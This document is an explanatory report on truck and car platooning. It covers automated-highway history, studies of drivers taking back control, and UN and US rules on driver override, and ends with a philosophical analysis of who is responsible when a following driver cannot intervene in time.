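In 1991, the US Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) describes the goal as "hands-off, feet-off" driving. A consortium that included General Motors and California PATH started work in 1994 and demonstrated its technology in San Diego in August 1997.

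California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* describes the platoon in that demonstration as eight Buicks driving 6.5 metres apart at up to full highway speed. Each car used radar and 50 radio updates a second to keep its distance, and steered by magnets buried every 1.2 metres along the lane. One photograph shows an engineer reading a newspaper in a moving car.

The main reason for such short gaps was road capacity. California PATH calculated that a lane of eight-car platoons, travelling 60 metres apart at 105 km/h, could carry about 4,300 vehicles an hour after allowing for cars joining and leaving, compared with about 2,000 for human drivers. Gaps long enough for a driver to react would have removed nearly all of this gain. With 5-metre cars and 1.5-second gaps between them, the lane would carry only about 2,150 vehicles an hour.

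California PATH also argued that a short gap makes collisions less severe, because the cars have little room to build up a difference in speed. If two cars start at the same speed and collide before the front one stops, their closing speed is:

c = √(2 × d × g)

Here c is the closing speed in metres per second, g is the gap in metres, and d is how much harder the front car brakes than the one behind, in m/s². If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind does not brake, they collide at 32 km/h from a gap of 6.5 metres and at 18 km/h from 2 metres. The trucks in the earlier example, 15 metres apart, collided at 48 km/h. California PATH hoped eventually to run cars less than 2 metres apart.

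California PATH's claim that even extreme braking could not cause a serious impact is therefore too strong for a 6.5-metre gap, unless the following car also brakes. If it brakes 2 m/s² less hard than the car in front, the closing speed falls to 18 km/h. But a driver who overrides the automation in one car can increase the difference in braking and make any collision more forceful. A 15-metre gap between trucks is long enough for a serious impact but still too short for a driver to prevent it.

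Dedicated lanes were meant to remove events that might require a driver. The Transportation Research Board describes lanes with fences or barriers that would keep out debris, animals and manually driven cars. Automated cars could also share lanes with ordinary traffic, but they would then probably need longer gaps between them, and the road would lose much of the extra capacity that automation provides.

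Even so, drivers of the San Diego cars still had a role. Buttons on the steering wheel switched the automation on and off. To leave the platoon, a car sent a request to the lead car by radio, dropped back once it received permission, and then changed lanes automatically. If the radio failed, the system widened some gaps to as much as 15 metres. If an actuator (a device that works the throttle, brakes or steering) failed, the system prompted the driver to intervene. California PATH expected this to be rare, but actuator failures are among those that leave the driver the least time to act.

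### Returning control at exits

Drivers also had to take over at the end of every trip. Preliminary studies for the programme concluded that the system should test whether drivers were ready and return control only to those who actively engaged with the car before leaving the automated lane.

*Human Factors in the Automated Highway System*, a research summary from the US highway agency's programme, describes a simulator test of this handover with 60 drivers, 24 of them aged 65 or over. Each driver sat in the middle car of three in an automated left-hand lane. Cars in the lane travelled at 105, 129 or 153 km/h, with gaps from 1.8 to 42.5 metres. Drivers got 60 seconds' notice of their exit, then had to move into ordinary traffic, where the speed limit was 89 km/h.

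The younger drivers collided with another vehicle in 1.4% of their exits, and the older drivers crossed a lane line without completing the lane change in 5.6% of theirs. Neither group had made either error in identical lane changes during practice. At the younger drivers' rate, a commuter who left the automated lane twice a day would have a collision about every 36 working days. Drivers would presumably improve with practice, but the collision rate would have to fall a great deal to be acceptable on a real road.

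The drivers had plenty of warning, so the likely problem was speed. People leaving the 153 km/h lane were still travelling at about 113 km/h when they joined the slower traffic. A separate lane for slowing down might have helped. The researchers calculated that, without one, a speed difference of more than 16 km/h between the lanes could reduce the automated lane's capacity. Truck platoons usually travel no faster than the surrounding traffic, so this finding matters less for them.

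### What the critics objected to

Some safety experts thought automated highways would prevent few deaths. According to the Transportation Research Board, the most likely place to start was urban Interstates, which carried nearly 15% of US traffic but had only 5% of the fatal crashes. Engineers questioned whether anyone could build and maintain a system that tolerated failures, and a failure in a tight platoon might involve many vehicles.

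Other critics objected to the lanes themselves, because local governments would have to pay for new ones or take existing ones away from drivers who could not afford an automated car. Faster commuting might encourage people to live further out and drive more, and cars leaving the automated lanes would crowd the streets around the exits. Manufacturers worried about lawsuits, since a crash would more often be the fault of the equipment.

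The Department of Transportation withdrew its funding while the Transportation Research Board was reviewing the programme. The department was short of research money and preferred technologies it could introduce sooner, such as collision warnings. The board agreed with the decision. It thought that seven years was too short to choose a national design, and that the consortium could not objectively evaluate an idea it was also supposed to promote. These reasons don't settle whether a driver should have been able to intervene.

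### Did drivers step in when the automation failed?

An experiment in the Netherlands tested what would happen if an automated highway system required human intervention. *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) addresses comments on the experiment, including questions about using a simulator to study how people respond to automated highways.

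Twenty people drove an ordinary car and an automated one in the simulator. In the automated car, they followed other vehicles at headways of 1 second and 0.25 seconds, and also led a platoon. In a further test, the automation failed to respond to an unexpected event. The car would end up 0.1 metres behind the vehicle ahead unless the driver took over speed control.

Only half of the 20 participants took over. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, but even three-quarters would be far too low for an emergency backup. Heart rates and self-ratings suggested that participants were less alert and made less mental effort during automated driving. De Waard and colleagues concluded that a system that relies on drivers to take back control should not give them a passive role, and should make its failures obvious.

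In the Dutch study, the automation had not detected the event, so the drivers had to notice the danger themselves. In Zhang's later failure test, all 22 truck drivers received a warning and avoided a crash. The Dutch result is therefore strong evidence against relying on drivers to notice silent failures, but weaker evidence about failures that set off an alarm.

Most participants also preferred the 1-second headway to 0.25 seconds and named loss of control as a drawback of automated driving. Their preference conflicted with the programme's aim of increasing capacity, which depended on shorter gaps.

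### SARTRE: a professional driver instead of a protected lane

SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment), an EU-funded project that ran from 2009 to 2012, kept the short gaps but dropped the dedicated lane because rebuilding motorways would have cost too much. A professional driver would lead up to eight vehicles through ordinary traffic, and the commuters behind could do something else until they wanted to leave.

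In the first successful trial, at Volvo's test track in Sweden, the driver of a car following a truck took his hands off the wheel, read a newspaper and drank coffee. In 2012, a truck led three cars on a public road in Spain at up to 90 km/h, with gaps of no more than 6 metres. At 90 km/h, a 6-metre gap is a headway of 0.24 seconds, almost the same as the shorter headway in the Dutch experiment.

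The lead driver could choose a sensible speed and avoid trouble ahead, but could not stop another car from cutting in or repair a following car whose brakes had failed. If the lead truck braked at 6 m/s² and the car behind did not respond, the 6-metre gap would close in 1.4 seconds. A driver reading a newspaper could hardly intervene in that time. SARTRE's followers could leave the platoon at will, which gave them control over their journey, but the automation still had to handle every emergency.

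### Supervised trucks in mixed traffic

California PATH later took a more cautious approach with trucks. Nowakowski and colleagues reserved the shortest gaps for dedicated lanes because other vehicles could hardly cross between the trucks, and the platoon would struggle to respond to other drivers' mistakes. For ordinary roads, they proposed longer gaps and called this a "string" of trucks to distinguish it from a tightly coupled platoon.

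In one design, a driver chose which truck to join from a list on a display, and the lead truck slowed to let the new one catch up. The driver then steered, watched for cars cutting in, and braked if the system failed to respond to one. If the radio signal dropped out or disagreed with the truck's own sensors, the system slowly widened the gap without asking the driver to do anything.

Nowakowski and colleagues also considered how one driver's intervention affects the others. A truck has to keep broadcasting its speed and braking after its driver switches the system off, because the trucks behind still depend on that data. Their test trucks had an emergency switch that cut the automation. When someone used it, the truck had to signal the trucks behind to ignore further automatic commands. A safety observer in the lead truck would warn the following drivers of hazards by voice radio.

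Japan's first public trial of supervised platooning, in 2018, gave following drivers less to do. Volvo Group's *UD Trucks in Japan’s first truck-platooning operation* describes three trucks driving 35 metres apart. All three drivers could hold the steering wheel, but only the lead driver was allowed to use the accelerator and brake. This restriction presumably applied only to normal driving. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 35 metres in almost 1.6 seconds, so a ban on emergency braking would have wasted most of the time that the longer gap gave following drivers.

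Other traffic often entered those longer gaps. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, recorded 222 cut-ins over about 5,400 km of supervised platooning, or one every 24 km. At 80 km/h, a following driver would have to watch the system handle one about every 18 minutes. Cars tended to stay in the gap longer on two-lane roads than on three-lane ones, and fewer cut in at night. MLIT therefore recommended running these platoons at night on three-lane roads.

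Ohio and Indiana began using linked pairs of trucks for freight on Interstate 70 in 2025, with a driver in each cab. Counts of how often those drivers intervene would be more useful for judging everyday supervision than the Japanese figures, which come from test crews who know researchers are watching them.

### Japan's trucks with empty driving seats

METI, Japan's economy ministry, describes an international standard that defines platooning as a technology supervised by drivers on board. Japan's best-known platoon did not meet that definition, because nobody was in the driving seats of the second and third trucks. On 22 February 2021, its three trucks made two round trips on a 15-kilometre section of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, driving at up to 80 km/h and about 5 to 9 metres apart.

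Safety staff sat in the passenger seats of the following trucks, according to MLIT's announcement, *高速道路におけるトラックの後続車無人隊列走行技術を実現しました* (2021). The run covered only about 60 km, so it showed that the technology could work but gave little evidence of how often it would fail.

MLIT called the method "electronic towing". Fully driverless trucks need very reliable perception and decision-making, and detailed digital maps, but a truck that follows a human driver can leave much of this to the person in front. The trucks were meant to reduce the number of drivers on long overnight routes, such as Tokyo to Osaka, where operators found it hardest to recruit, so a driver in each cab would have defeated their purpose.

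The lead driver took on the work of the drivers absent from the following trucks. The trade site 42HOW (2021) reports that the lead driver could start and stop those trucks' engines, change their gears, and apply or release their parking brakes. A screen showed each truck's distance, fuel, water temperature and faults. MLIT noted that the driver had to monitor this information while handling a line of trucks 54 metres long, and that the trials used only drivers with a towing licence.

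The system responded to most problems automatically. After a minor fault, the trucks slowed to 50 km/h. After a serious fault or a cut-in, the following trucks made an emergency stop with their warning lights on. MLIT reports that they stopped in the traffic lane and that the project still had to work out how to recover them. A supervising driver could have driven on or steered to the hard shoulder, but the lead driver could do neither for a truck that had lost its electronic link.

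The project recorded 17 near misses, mostly cut-ins and attempted cut-ins, over about 41,000 km of road tests, nearly all with drivers still in the following trucks. Nine happened where the road lost a lane, often because of construction. The rate was one per 2,400 km, about a hundredth of the cut-in rate for the supervised platoons. The roads and counting methods differed, but the shorter gap and the warning signs on the trucks probably discouraged other drivers from cutting in. At that rate, a platoon driving 100,000 km a year would still have about 41 near misses. If even a few of them ended with two trucks stopped in a motorway lane, the platoon could create more danger than it removed.

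Japan then shifted its focus to trucks that can drive themselves. UD Trucks (2024) describes a follow-on project that aims to put them on expressways from fiscal 2026. Japan also revived the dedicated lane in a weaker form. The Japan Times (2025) reported plans for a priority lane for self-driving trucks along about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., from March 2025. Ordinary vehicles could still use the lane, so it would reduce conflicts with other traffic but not eliminate them.

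### The 2026 case for human-led platoons

In *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for returning to something like the Japanese arrangement, with a professional driver leading automated trucks. The lead driver would handle situations that are hard for automation, such as snow, unusual roadworks and remote roads with poor maps and no phone signal. The following trucks could gain experience in this simpler setting and later learn to drive alone.

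A truck that can drive itself would solve the worst problem in the Japanese trial, because it would not have to stop in the lane when a car cuts in. But the better a truck drives alone, the less it needs a leader, so the argument for a leader is strongest while automated trucks can handle a cut-in but not a snowstorm.

Lu and colleagues support their proposal with a review of 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026, drawn from official investigations and news reports. They attribute 31 crashes (58.5%) to truck drivers and 13 (24.5%) to other road users. The remaining nine fall under mechanical failures, weather and other causes. The truck drivers' mistakes included fatigue, following too closely, driving too fast for the conditions and ignoring stop signs.

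These figures support automation much better than they support a human leader. If truck drivers cause most serious crashes, the proposal still relies on a driver and makes other trucks follow that driver's decisions. One lead driver would replace three drivers, so if lead drivers made mistakes as often as other drivers, the 31 driver-caused crashes might fall to about ten. But each of those crashes could now involve three trucks. Fully driverless trucks would eliminate driver-caused crashes but add an unknown number caused by the automation. The review includes no platoons or driverless trucks, so it cannot show which would be safer.

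The crashes also weaken the argument that winter driving calls for a human leader. Lu and colleagues want a human leader partly because drivers can judge snow and ice from subtle signs. Yet their examples include a Michigan truck driver who lost control on an icy road and hit an oncoming vehicle, and they list poor handling in bad weather among drivers' common mistakes. Automation may do worse, since snow hides lane markings and interferes with sensors, but the review does not compare the two.

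Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The discussion of truck drivers' mistakes includes a tunnel fire in Wyoming that began when a pickup lost control. Lu and colleagues blame a crash in British Columbia on illegal overtaking, but the headline of the news item they cite mentions brake failure. A few such cases could noticeably change the percentages, because the sample has only 53 crashes, chosen because they were serious enough to attract attention.

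A lead driver is already at the scene when a driverless truck encounters something it can't handle, and can respond without a phone connection. This is the stronger part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on the crash figures. A trial on a remote winter route could measure the benefit by comparing how often human-led and independent trucks have to stop.

### Who can intervene when a truck drives alone?

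Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, started regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Lu and colleagues report that Aurora passed 100,000 driverless miles within months, opened a route from Fort Worth to El Paso, and planned to deploy more than 200 trucks. Its competitor Kodiak uses driverless trucks to carry sand for the oil industry in the Permian Basin.

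In May 2025, at the request of the truck maker Paccar, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat of the Dallas to Houston trucks, though the automation still did all the driving. Lu and colleagues omit this and describe the trucks as having nobody on board. The observer has even less to do than the participants in the Dutch experiment, half of whom failed to take over. An observer can report problems or deal with a stopped truck, but would be a poor backup for a sudden failure.

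Other developers rely on remote staff. Waabi is a Canadian company whose system drives Volvo trucks. According to Lu and colleagues, its remote staff supervise the fleet and give high-level instructions, while the truck makes every safety-critical decision. Staff might tell a truck to take another route, for example, but they would not apply its brakes. Waabi rejects real-time remote driving because the connection introduces a delay.

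A calculation supports this division of work. Suppose video and commands take 0.3 seconds in total to travel between the truck and a remote operator, who is already watching and reacts in 1.5 seconds. At 105 km/h, the truck covers about 52 metres before it starts to respond. If the operator is looking at something else and needs 5.5 seconds, the average for truck drivers who had been holding a tablet, the distance grows to about 170 metres. Eliminating the transmission delay would shorten each distance by less than 9 metres. These times are illustrative, not measurements of Waabi's or Aurora's staff.

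Remote staff can therefore help most once the truck is already in a safe state. The truck can slow down or stop, report the problem and wait for an answer, so a delay of several seconds no longer endangers it. The delay may still endanger other people because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a truck waiting on the hard shoulder is itself a hazard. On a road without a phone signal, the truck might wait there until somebody arrives.

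An automated truck driving alone does not have to stay 15 metres behind another truck to justify its technology, so it can keep a gap of two seconds or more and brake early. Developers have removed the need for such fast human intervention by giving up the short gap and its fuel savings, but they have not found a way for people to intervene faster.

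## What do the law and technical rules say about override?

Most rules that could apply to a truck platoon require that the driver be able to override the automation or switch it off. Few ensure that the driver has time to do so safely. One UN regulation, for systems that drive without supervision, also lets the automation suppress a driver's input when it is about to cause a collision.

Platooning raises three separate legal questions: whether trucks may follow each other this closely, whether a driver must be able to override the automation, and who must be on board. A country could exempt platoons from its following-distance rule and still require a driver in every cab, or it could allow empty cabs only at ordinary distances.

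### What the Vienna Convention requires

The 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* was written for human drivers. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Most European countries have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

Since 2016, Article 8 has also covered systems that influence how a vehicle drives. Such a system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international technical rules, such as the UN's vehicle regulations. A system that does not meet them is still compatible if the driver can override it or switch it off. An off switch is therefore enough, even if the driver has to take over 15 metres behind a trailer after using it.

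The 2016 change left in place a separate duty in Article 13 to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows or stops. The article gives no distance and does not specify whose reaction time counts. In the earlier example of trucks with slightly unequal brakes, 15 metres was enough for the automation but not for a human driver. Article 13 also requires heavy vehicles outside towns to leave room for overtaking vehicles to pull in, though authorities may exempt convoys.

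Article 34 bis, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with national rules and any applicable international ones. This applies only in the country whose national rules the system meets, so a driverless following truck could be legal in one country and need a driver in the next.

### Which vehicles the UN regulations cover

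UN vehicle regulations govern a vehicle's design. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type for approval, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. Category M covers passenger vehicles, N covers goods vehicles and O covers trailers. Heavy trucks are in N2 and N3.

The United Nations' original *Regulation No. 79* (1988), which covers steering, applied to all three vehicle categories. Under the 2008 version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers must always be able to override steering assistance by a deliberate action. That version gave no general approval to steering controlled by signals from outside the vehicle, partly because of concerns about who would have primary control. A following truck that steers using its own cameras would avoid that restriction, but one that follows steering commands from the lead truck might not.

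The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping. These Level 3 systems control speed and steering on roads that have separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation applies to categories M (passenger vehicles) and N (goods vehicles), and a truck that uses the system while towing must meet the requirements together with its trailer. Countries approved the extension to goods vehicles by 37 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

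*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations, 2024) applies to vehicles in categories M and N. It covers Level 2 systems, which help with both speed and steering but need a supervising driver, and it leaves responsibility for control with that driver.

| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | M, N and O | M and N | M and N |
| System | Steering | Speed and steering, unsupervised | Speed and steering, supervised |
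| Following distance for heavy trucks | Not covered | 40 m at 60 km/h; national rules at higher speeds | National rules |
| Can the driver override? | Yes, for steering assistance | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, at any time |
| Driver in the seat | Assumed | Required | Required |

None of these regulations closely fits a platoon in which the automation controls only speed and the driver steers, as in Peloton's system. The treaty's option of an override or off switch matters most for such a platoon. The Council of the EU listed all three regulations among those due for possible amendment in June 2026, so their current wording may differ in places.

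### When the automation may suppress a driver's input

Regulation 157 normally gives priority to the driver. Turning the wheel overrides the automatic steering once the driver passes a set threshold of force and duration. Pressing the brake overrides the automation if it would slow the vehicle harder than the system already is, so a light touch does not weaken automatic braking. The accelerator may also override the system, but only if the system still meets the regulation.

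Paragraph 6.3.6 makes an exception by allowing the system to reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input on any control if it has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input". The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one where braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the vehicle from hitting another road user or an obstacle. Manufacturers can choose whether to include this function. The regulation's introduction describes override as possible "at any time", which overstates the driver's power.

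Under this definition, the automation could intervene only very late in a platoon. Suppose a country allowed a 15-metre gap and a following driver accelerated at 0.3 m/s² towards a truck travelling at a steady speed. Braking at 5 m/s² could still prevent a collision until nearly ten seconds later, when the gap had shrunk to about a metre. In practice, the separate limit on the accelerator should stop the driver earlier, because the system must still keep a safe distance.

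It is less clear whether the automation could suppress a driver's hard braking to protect a truck close behind. The exception covers any control, including the brake, but the definition measures danger by how hard the vehicle itself would need to brake, which suggests its drafters were thinking of collisions ahead.

Two other provisions can delay or limit a takeover even if the driver did not cause the danger. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the imminent risk has passed. After a severe failure, it may handle override differently if the manufacturer has declared how and the approval body has assessed it.

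Regulation 171 gives the automation no comparable power over the driver. It describes assistance as working "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". Drivers must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5 kg load. Automatic emergency braking must remain available while the assistance is active, but it is a separate safety system.

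### Where the rules assume time that a short gap does not provide

Regulation 157 gives slow drivers time to take over. After the system requests a takeover, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the vehicle. Ten seconds would have been long enough for nearly all the takeovers in Zhang's first truck experiment.

The regulation also makes a platoon with 15-metre gaps hard to approve. At 60 km/h, a heavy truck must stay at least 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a headway of 2.4 seconds. At higher speeds, national law sets the minimum, so a country could permit a shorter gap. But the system must still avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, and 15 metres is too short for that if the following truck has much weaker brakes.

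After a severe failure, the system may start stopping the truck immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. The regulation allows that the system may then be unable to meet every requirement, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible. If a truck loses its braking control while following 15 metres behind a truck that is stopping, it cannot offer the driver a safe handover.

The problem is more serious under Regulation 171, because the driver is always the fallback. The manufacturer must ensure that the driver can control the effects of system failures and of switching the system off, allowing for reaction time. A driver 15 metres behind the truck ahead could not react in time to hard braking, so on a plain reading, a system that keeps trucks that close could not meet this requirement unless other equipment dealt with the failure.

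The same regulation requires a way to "safely override or deactivate the system at any time". When the gap between trucks is short, the requirements for safety and for override at any time conflict. Peloton's design prioritized safety, while Navistar's prioritized override at any time.

Switching off the system may also remove the help a driver needs to drop back. When a driver turns off a system approved under Regulation 171, the truck must not automatically change to another system that provides continuous speed control. Regulation 157 has a similar rule, which prevents drivers from mistakenly thinking that the vehicle is still driving itself. In a platoon, ordinary adaptive cruise control therefore cannot automatically take over widening the gap, so the system has to widen it before switching off.

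The monitoring rules allow lapses of attention that would be dangerous in a platoon. Under Regulation 171, the system must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. If the lead truck brakes at 6 m/s², a truck 15 metres behind that does not brake will hit it in about 2.2 seconds, so its driver could crash before the first warning is due.

### The status of the new UN regulation on automated driving

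A UN forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, but it was not yet in force in early December. The notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* counts 62 parties, so 13 would have to object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The same report gives January 2027 as the expected start. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a start date only about a month after the vote, but the notification sets the timing.

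The new regulation, numbered 185, covers goods vehicles of all sizes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers would have to show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), approval relies more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. For a driverless following truck, the manufacturer would presumably need to show in the safety case that the chosen gap between trucks is safe when their brakes differ and when equipment fails.

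At the same meeting, the forum changed about 90 regulations so they also work for vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without traditional driver controls. A truck without pedals cannot have a brake-pedal override, so the automation has to provide the fallback that other rules assign to a driver.

The United States, Canada and China have not joined the 1958 agreement. They voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. The UN vote therefore did not authorise driverless platoons on American roads.

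### Following distance in the United States

In the United States, state traffic law sets following distances. Many states use wording from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that forbids drivers from following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Some states add a fixed distance for trucks. California requires many large trucks to stay at least 300 feet (91 metres) behind one another outside business and residential districts, about six times the gap in a platoon whose trucks travel 15 metres apart.

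States have adapted their following-distance rules to platoons in different ways. Georgia exempted the vehicles behind the leader in a coordinated platoon from its rule against following too closely. Texas still requires drivers to leave enough distance, but allows them to use a system that links the trucks' brakes to help them do so.

The Georgia and Texas laws could lead to different results after a failure. If Georgia's exemption depends on a working link between the trucks, it may end when the radio fails, while the following truck is still at its platoon distance. In Texas, the driver has the duty throughout but may have lost the equipment that made the distance safe. Neither law allows for the roughly 20 seconds the truck may need to drop back.

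### Minnesota's approval process

Minnesota regulates platoons through individual plans. Under a 2019 law, an operator must submit a plan to the state transportation department, whose commissioner can approve or reject it. The law lists the basic information a plan must contain, and the department can ask for more. Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning* sets out the main limits:

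- A platoon may have no more than three trucks.
- It may use only freeways and expressways, and the department publishes a map of pre-approved routes.
- Every truck must have a driver in the driver's seat with a valid licence for that vehicle.
- Each truck must meet limits on height, width and weight.

The department also advises against platooning with hazardous materials, liquids or loose loads such as pipes and lumber.

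The drivers steer, watch the system and intervene when necessary. If a car cuts in, the automation adjusts the spacing or pauses platooning. If the system malfunctions, the driver in each truck takes control and must "drive and react as they do today without the system".

Suppose an operator applies to run two trucks 15 metres apart at 80 km/h, and the following truck's radar fails. The licensed driver takes over, as the rules require. But drivers without the system normally keep a longer gap, and at 15 metres this driver could not stop in time if the lead truck braked hard before the gap had grown.

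A longer gap would avoid this problem, as would backup equipment that could open the gap after a radar failure. The department's summary gives no minimum gap, but the department could ask the operator to show how the following truck would respond to each likely failure at the proposed distance. The commissioner could then reject a plan that relied on an impossible reaction time.

The requirement that every truck have a driver in the driver's seat would rule out both Japan's 2021 platoon and ENSEMBLE's driverless followers, no matter how reliable their automation became.

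### What the 2026 US strategy proposes for trucks

On 3 September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles covering fiscal years 2026 to 2030. In *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, Lockridge (2026) describes the strategy mainly as a roadmap for rules, research and guidance. It changes no regulations and does not give autonomous trucks a general right to operate nationwide.

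The existing federal rules for trucking companies still apply, but they were written for trucks with human drivers. It is unclear how some requirements should work for a driverless truck, including those on driver qualifications, working hours and roadside inspections. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) is developing proposals on how companies should operate, inspect, repair and maintain trucks with automated driving systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation also plans national safety standards for these systems and wants to make it easier for automated vehicles to cross state lines. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the department was still working to update the federal regulations in late October.

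These trucking proposals cover vehicles at Level 3 or above, whose automation can do the whole driving task. They would not directly settle how closely a supervised Level 1 or Level 2 truck may follow another. A company running such a platoon across several states would still have to check each state's following-distance law, and in Minnesota it would need an approved plan and a licensed driver in every truck.

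## Who is responsible for a following truck that its driver cannot control in time?

A following driver who gets a takeover request too late to act on it does not deserve blame for the resulting crash, even if the law treats that driver as in control. The public may still blame the driver, but most of the responsibility belongs to the people who chose the gap between trucks, the warning time and the roads, because they could have prevented the crash.

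### What a responsibility gap is

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an automated system causes serious harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that if nobody could predict or control such machines, society would have to give up either the machines or human responsibility for what they do.

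A platoon can create the same problem without any machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that when many people contribute to a crash, each may have a good excuse. Of the four kinds of gap they distinguish, two apply most directly here. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not see that preventing harm is their job, or cannot do it. A platoon has both gaps if the driver has no time to act and the designer assumes that acting is up to the driver.

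Naming the driver as responsible does not solve the problem. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, call it a form of defamation to publicly blame someone for a death they had no real chance of preventing. They accept that drivers may have a duty to intervene, but only if the driver could reasonably foresee the danger and react in time. They were writing about fully autonomous cars, but a driver 15 metres behind a braking truck also has no real chance of preventing a crash.

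Most people do not seem to judge crashes this way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people online about a partly automated car that suddenly requested a takeover and then crashed. The driver had been paying full attention in some versions and was distracted in others. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame those drivers less or the manufacturer more. On a 100-point scale, the manufacturer's share of the blame was about 56 points below the driver's.

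Blaming a driver who chose to read the news is reasonable, but participants were about as harsh on one whose mind had wandered. Most of them had little or no experience with such cars, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how supervising automation affects attention. A jury that heard expert evidence on this might judge differently.

### Tracking and tracing

The concept of meaningful human control is an attempt to define when a person really controls an automated system. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments supported the principle but nobody had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet.

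Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts around it, not just get the right result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a following truck that avoids roadworks only because it copies the truck ahead is not responding to the roadworks.

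Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but think safety is the user's job, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system, nobody meets the condition.

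Responsibility can also depend on what someone did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot's duty to check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will allow any action the pilot may need to take. Designers must make that check possible. A platoon driver would have a similar duty before joining, but could fulfil it only if somebody had explained what happens when the lead truck swerves.

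### The work-zone crash

In a 2021 paper, Calvert and colleagues applied these conditions to an imaginary crash. Three identical trucks are platooning in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, and the following trucks control their own speed and steering. Roadworks close the right-hand lane ahead. The lead driver sees them but expects the automation to change lanes. When it does not, the driver takes the wheel and swerves into the left-hand lane a few tens of metres before the roadworks.

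The first following truck cannot copy such a sharp manoeuvre, so it requests an immediate takeover. By then it is about 30 metres from the roadworks and travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), which leaves 1.5 seconds. Its driver has been monitoring the truck properly and already knows about the roadworks, but cannot take over in time. The truck crashes into the work zone, followed by the third truck.

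Even a driver who reacted instantly could not have stopped before the work zone. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes 40 metres, so the truck would have entered the work zone at 36 km/h. A driver who needed one second to react would have entered it at about 62 km/h. Changing lanes would not have worked either, because moving 3.5 metres sideways with an acceleration of 2 m/s², a firm manoeuvre for a loaded truck, takes about 2.6 seconds and 53 metres.

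The driver had the legal right to take over at any point, and the brake and steering wheel worked. But in the last 30 metres, the driver could not have prevented the crash by braking or steering.

The table shows how the two conditions apply to each person. It also includes the operator (the trucking company), which Calvert and colleagues leave out of this case.

| | Tracking: did the trucks respond to this person's reasons? | Tracing: could this person understand the system and answer for it? |
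|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | The lead truck did, but the others could not follow the swerve | Only partly, because the driver misjudged what the automation would do |
| Following driver | Only to the general aim of reaching the destination | No, because the driver could not act in 1.5 seconds |
| Designer | The system worked as designed until the swerve | Disputed |
| Operator | The trucks platooned on its route as planned | Only if it knew how they would behave near roadworks |

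Calvert and colleagues consider tracking largely satisfied, since the system still served the drivers' general aims and could not be expected to perform a manoeuvre outside its ODD. They think the failure was mainly one of tracing. Their judgement on tracking seems too generous, because every driver also had a reason not to hit the roadworks, and the following trucks did not respond to that reason.

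They also conclude that the designer lacked control, because the trucks had left the conditions the system was designed for. This is the weakest step in their analysis. The designer decided that the truck would respond to a sharp swerve by handing over to the driver at once, and could have worked out beforehand how little time that would leave the driver. A designer can expect lead drivers to swerve sometimes, and the US hazard analysis by Polinori and colleagues listed this event. If the designer was in a position to understand the danger, the designer can be held responsible for the crash after all.

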